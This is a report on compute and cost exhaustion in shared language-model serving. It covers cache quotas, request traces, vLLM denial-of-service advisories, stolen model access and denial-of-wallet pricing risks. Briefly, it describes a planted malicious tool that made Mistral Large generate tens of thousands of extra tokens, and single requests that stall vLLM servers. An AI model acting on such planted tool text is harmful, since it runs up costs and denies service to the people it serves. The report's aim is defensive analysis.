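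*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes cache quotas for organisations that share a server. Each department gets part of the cache, and each user session gets part of its department's share. The paper notes that PagedAttention, the method vLLM uses to manage memory, doesn't enforce such quotas itself. In *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, Li and colleagues list isolation between users among the open problems in cache management. Isolation is harder when requests share text, because the server can't free a shared block while any request still needs it, and the quota rules have to specify whose allowance the block counts towards.

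### Predicting output length

If the server knew each output's length in advance, it could reserve the right amount of memory and count the full output toward the user's usage when the request starts. In one version of the Virtual Token Counter, the server predicts that the next output will be as long as the average of the user's last five. It adds the predicted usage to the user's counter when the request starts, then corrects the counter as the actual tokens are generated. This prevents the server from admitting many long requests from one user before that user's counter has caught up.

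Predicting output length can help a server divide service more evenly among users in ordinary use, but Sheng and colleagues show that it doesn't improve the worst case. If a user's last five outputs averaged 400 tokens and the next one runs to 8,000, the server counts only a twentieth of it at the start. The user's counter rises as the output continues, which delays their later requests, but the current request keeps its place and memory until it finishes or the server preempts it.

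## Records from services in operation

In the attack experiments on shared servers, researchers chose both the traffic and the attack. Operators' records show how long real requests are, who sends them and how unevenly they arrive. The most detailed public records are traces, which list each request's arrival time and token counts but normally leave out the text.

### How long real requests are

*A Year in LLM Serving* analyses a trace of every text request to Chutes, a platform that hosts open-weight models, from April 2025 to April 2026. In that period, 314,970 users sent 6.12 billion requests, with 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens. The average request had about 5,850 input tokens and 412 output tokens.

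Inputs to individual requests ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, while most outputs had between 10 and 1,000. The median output fell from a few hundred tokens at the start of the year to fewer than 100 near the end, but the median input stayed in the thousands. MiniMax-M2.5, which people used heavily for coding and agents, had longer inputs and shorter outputs than the platform as a whole, and DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite pattern.

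Input tokens outnumbered output tokens by 14 to 1, but decode took most of a typical request's time. Median duration grew in proportion to output length and hardly depended on input length, while time to first token grew mainly with input length. The operation counts predict the same pattern. With Llama-3.1-8B running alone on an H100, a request of average size needs at least 0.10 seconds of prefill and 2.1 seconds of decode.

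In a batch of 32 such requests, each user waits 5.1 seconds for decode, but the operator uses only 0.16 seconds of GPU decode time per request. Prefill then accounts for about 40% of the GPU time, if no prompt is in the prefix cache.

The Chutes trace also records which instance, or running copy of a model, handled each request. On one popular model, the 90th percentile of time to first token rose sharply once an instance's load passed a high threshold, especially for long prompts. Decode time depended mostly on output length and little on load. In the Fill and Squeeze experiments, other users' wait for the first token also increased far more than their time per output token. The trace supports the idea that a busy server delays new requests more than running ones, though it can't show what caused any particular overload.

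In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud. For models without reasoning, output lengths fitted an exponential distribution very well, with one clear exception. A stop token with the same probability at every step would produce this distribution, which supports the simple formula for how many responses a cap cuts off. Under this distribution, a response that has reached 2,000 tokens has the same expected remaining length as one that has just begun, so a scheduler learns little about the remaining work from the output length so far.

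The formula fits reasoning models less well. On DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning was on average up to four times as long as the answer.

Average lengths also change during the day, by a factor of up to 1.63 for inputs and 1.46 for outputs. If an operator sets the output cap at four times the average measured at the quietest hour, the cap cuts off 1.8% of responses at that hour under the exponential model. If the average later rises by a factor of 1.46, the same cap cuts off 6.5%.

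### Heavy users and bursts

A few clients can send most of the traffic. On one of Alibaba's smaller models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. DeepSeek-R1's traffic was less concentrated, but the ten busiest of its 25,913 clients sent half of the requests. These figures count requests, and the shares of tokens or GPU time could be quite different. A client can be a company's chatbot with many users, so blocking one heavy client could cut off thousands of people.

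On Chutes, most users sent relatively few requests to a small number of models, while a small group sent very many to a wide range. *A Year in LLM Serving* suggests that the second group may include automated applications and services that route requests between models. On one popular model, many accounts became active in the same period, possibly because customers divide their traffic between accounts to stay under the platform's limits. If so, some customers already get around per-account limits in ordinary use.

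Heavy users can also take up extra memory. When load was high, Chutes spread a user's requests over many instances, and several instances stored nearly the same KV cache. These copies displace other users' cached text, which then needs a new prefill. Experiments on a single server don't capture this effect.

A server that can handle the average load may not handle bursts of requests. A common measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. It is 1 when requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and higher when they come in clusters. Researchers had often tested language model servers with traffic from Microsoft's Azure Functions, a service that runs small programs on demand. According to *BurstGPT* (2024), that traffic is much less bursty than real language model traffic.

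On Alibaba's cloud, the largest general model had bursty traffic on Monday and Tuesday but steady traffic by Thursday. Xiang and colleagues traced much of this variation to a few large clients. One burst on a Tuesday night, for example, coincided with a peak in a single client's traffic. Requests to reasoning models were much less bursty. On Chutes, most models had bursty traffic, and busy periods tended to follow one another.

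Kingman's formula, a standard approximation for a queue with one server, gives an idea of the effect on waiting time:

$$\text{average wait} \approx s \cdot \frac{u}{1-u} \cdot \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the average time to serve a request, $u$ is the share of time the server is busy, and $c_a$ and $c_s$ are the coefficients of variation of the gaps between requests and of the service times. If requests take one second on average, the server is busy 90% of the time and both coefficients are 1, the average wait is 9 seconds. Raising $c_a$ to 2 increases the wait to 22.5 seconds, although the total work is the same. A few very long requests raise $c_s$, which also increases the wait. Uneven arrivals and lengths make the queue longer on a server with continuous batching too, although it doesn't follow the formula exactly.

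Honest customers can cause the same kind of delay as an attacker. If a trace leaves out the text of the requests, nobody can tell from it whether a long response came from a puzzle planted by an attacker or from a hard question.

### Flaws in serving software

Before prefill, ordinary code unpacks the request, arranges the conversation, splits it into tokens and prepares any images. This can take longer than running the model. Among Alibaba's requests with images, half spent three quarters of their time to first token on steps before prefill, such as downloading and encoding the images.

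The code that prepares a model's inputs can also scale badly with input length, but the operation counts leave it out. An advisory from April 2025 describes such a flaw in vLLM. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025), an entry in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, traces the problem to the code that prepares inputs with images or sound. This code replaced each placeholder with a run of repeated tokens and joined lists in a way that took quadratic time.

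Joining lists becomes quadratic if every join copies everything so far. Adding $k$ pieces of $r$ tokens each then requires copying

$$r + 2r + \dots + kr = \frac{r\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per piece, 20 pieces require 210,000 copies and 200 pieces require 20.1 million, about 96 times as many for ten times the input. Unlike the quadratic term in attention, this cost is easy to avoid, because a program can write each piece once in its final place and get the same list.

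vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions from 0.8.0 up to the fix as affected and gives a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, which is medium. On the day of publication, MITRE's record gave the exploitation status as "poc", for proof of concept. That means a demonstration existed, which is weaker evidence than an observed attack.

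Two other flaws, both listed in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, stayed in vLLM for much longer. In *PYSEC-2026-2013*, chat templates could consume so much processor time or memory that the server stopped responding to other requests. *PYSEC-2026-2012*, which was present in 33 releases, let any authenticated user deny service to others through chat and tokenization requests.

A case from 2026 more closely resembles the attacks on shared servers. VulDB's *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service* reports that a single valid request could delay other users' requests by seconds to minutes, or keep them from receiving a first token while it ran. The server remained responsive, so a simple health check might not have revealed the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* notes that a fix was awaiting acceptance when the record came out in May. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* rates the flaw moderate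 and lists three of the company's AI products that include the affected software.

Two more advisories followed in August. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73559* describes how one request from an authenticated client could exhaust processor time, memory and the slots for running requests. A limit on requests per minute would not have prevented this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026) classifies the flaw as uncontrolled resource consumption. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* describes a flaw in which vLLM processed some oversized data before applying its length limits, so the limits could not prevent that processing.

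| Flaw | Affected vLLM versions | Fix | Source of the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-46560 | 0.8.0 to before 0.8.5 | 0.8.5 | Preparing images and sound |
| CVE-2025-61620 | 0.5.1 to before 0.11.0 | 0.11.0 | Chat templates |
| CVE-2025-62426 | 0.5.5 to before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 | Chat and tokenization requests |
| CVE-2026-9540 | 0.19.0 | Awaiting acceptance in May 2026 | Poor isolation between requests |
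| CVE-2026-73559 | 0.19.0 to before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 | One request taking many places |
| CVE-2026-71486 | Before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 | Length checks that came too late |

All six concern vLLM, but this is weak evidence that it is less safe than its competitors, because researchers may examine widely used open-source software more closely.

An advisory shows what a flaw could do, but not whether anyone has used it against a working service. To confirm that compute-intensive inputs caused an outage, an operator would have to match particular requests with delays for other customers. This can't be done from the traces, which omit the text of the requests, or from the advisories, which contain no traffic data.

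The reference list of *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, published by the security non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), includes one real incident, a denial-of-service attack on the software company Sourcegraph that involved manipulated usage limits. This manipulation points to a failure of access control, so the incident isn't evidence that unusually compute-intensive prompts can bring down a service.

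### Stolen access to models

Criminals have caused large, documented losses by stealing access to models. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes cases they investigated. The thieves get passwords, access keys or active login sessions, then run models at the victim's expense. Some victims had never used the cloud provider's language models before the thieves switched them on.

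*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the thieves' access. In one case, the thieves made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. At 20 cents each, 500,000 calls would cost $100,000.

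Many thieves resell the access. They combine stolen keys behind a gateway that passes customers' requests on to the models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a gateway that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim was charged almost $1 million. A reseller that paid for its own access would need nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to cover such a bill.

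These losses don't show a latency attack, since the published figures measure charges rather than delays. The thieves want useful answers, so they have no reason to make a model repeat itself or to slow the service down. Half a million ordinary requests can cost as much as a smaller number of very long ones. The stolen calls could still disrupt the victim's own applications by using up the company's quota.

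At losses of $100,000 a day, a company that checks its spending every six hours could lose $25,000 between checks. One attacker watched the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim had lost, and kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to avoid controls. Sugue's list of recommended measures includes spending caps, quotas for each model and access keys with restricted uses. A cap, unlike an alert, can stop the charges before anyone reacts.

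### Who pays for long requests

Under per-token pricing, the bill for a request with $n$ input tokens and $m$ output tokens is

$$p_{\text{in}}\,n + p_{\text{out}}\,m$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. A provider may also charge less for cached input or more for very long prompts.

Suppose a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The earlier example with 10,000 tokens in and 100 out costs 1.05 cents, and the one with 100 in and 10,000 out costs 5.01 cents. The second takes about 70 times as long when it has a GPU to itself but costs less than five times as much.

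Charging five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens can be reasonable on a busy server. In large batches of short requests, Llama used between 3.5 and 11 times as much GPU time for an output token as for an input token. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, the ratio was 120, so the same prices would be far too low for long outputs after long prompts. A surcharge on long prompts would help cover the difference. Discounts for cached input are similarly based on the computation saved.

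Customers can't always predict the bill from the visible answer. daily.dev's *Thinking tokens are the new denial of wallet attack surface*, a short summary on a news site for programmers, notes that providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens at the output rate. It also cites a study by Stanford and UC Berkeley in which the model with the lower listed price cost more to use in 21.8% of comparisons. In one benchmark, a model whose listed price was 1.7 times lower ended up costing 28 times as much. If the price difference was the same for all tokens, that model must have used about 48 times as many tokens as the other.

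At the example prices, the malicious tool that raised Mistral Large's output from 87 to 57,255 tokens would raise the output cost per query from 0.04 to 29 cents. Repeated input would add to this cost. Whoever pays for the tokens bears the extra cost, even if someone else planted the tool.

Flat subscriptions move this risk to the provider. In a talk at the NDSS security conference, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that some subscriptions offer unrestricted use for a fixed fee, while the cost of generating text rises with output length. At the example prices, about 70 of the manipulated queries would produce output worth as much as a $20 monthly fee.

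A few heavy users can make such a plan unprofitable without any attack. Suppose 100 people pay $20 each, 95 of them use $5 worth of computing, and the other five use $400 worth each. The provider earns $2,000 and spends $2,475. Limiting everyone to $100 worth of use would cut spending to $975 and affect only those five people. But with a limit, the extra tokens from planted text use up the victim's allowance and may leave the victim without access for the rest of the period, even though the bill stays the same.

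| Arrangement | Who bears the cost of extra tokens |
|---|---|
| A customer pays per token | The customer |
| A company pays per token and charges its own users a flat fee | The company in the middle |
| A provider sells a subscription with a usage limit | The provider up to the limit, then the subscriber through lost access |
| A company runs a model on its own GPUs | The company through hardware costs, or its users through longer waits |

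The second arrangement is especially vulnerable, because a company's costs can grow without limit while its income stays fixed. OWASP uses the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit pay-per-use pricing to create unsustainable costs.

### What OWASP advises

OWASP includes denial of wallet in a broader category called unbounded consumption, in which an application lets users run a model excessively and without control. The category also covers denial of service and attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers. Some of the 15 measures in the 2025 guidance, such as watermarking outputs, mainly address copying. The measures most relevant to long requests are limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts, monitoring of resource use and limits on queued actions. OWASP also advises designing the system to keep some functions working under heavy load.

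In August 2026, unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth place on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. The rise doesn't show how much more common attacks had become, because a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the ranking and incident data only one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). ReversingLabs (2026) reports that the incident data consisted of 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP (2026) described the new edition as a test of experts' judgment against thousands of real-world incidents, but vulnerability databases mainly record flaws, so the data can't show how often long requests have delayed real users.

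The 2026 edition places more emphasis on the difference between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the victim. Invicti lists reasoning models, image or audio inputs, and connected tools among the factors that can multiply the cost of a single request. The new guidance therefore treats limits on the number of requests as insufficient and adds token-based limits, spending caps and circuit breakers for agents. A circuit breaker automatically stops an agent when its activity passes a threshold, such as a total number of tokens for a task.

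Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) mentions only request quotas when it describes the advice on usage limits. Such quotas would slow a thief who makes 17 calls a second but do little against the malicious tool or the vLLM flaws that an attacker could exploit with only one request.

If all of a company's users share one spending cap of $1,000 a day, an attacker who uses it up shuts out everyone else until the next day. Smaller caps for each user prevent this, unless the attacker can easily open more accounts.
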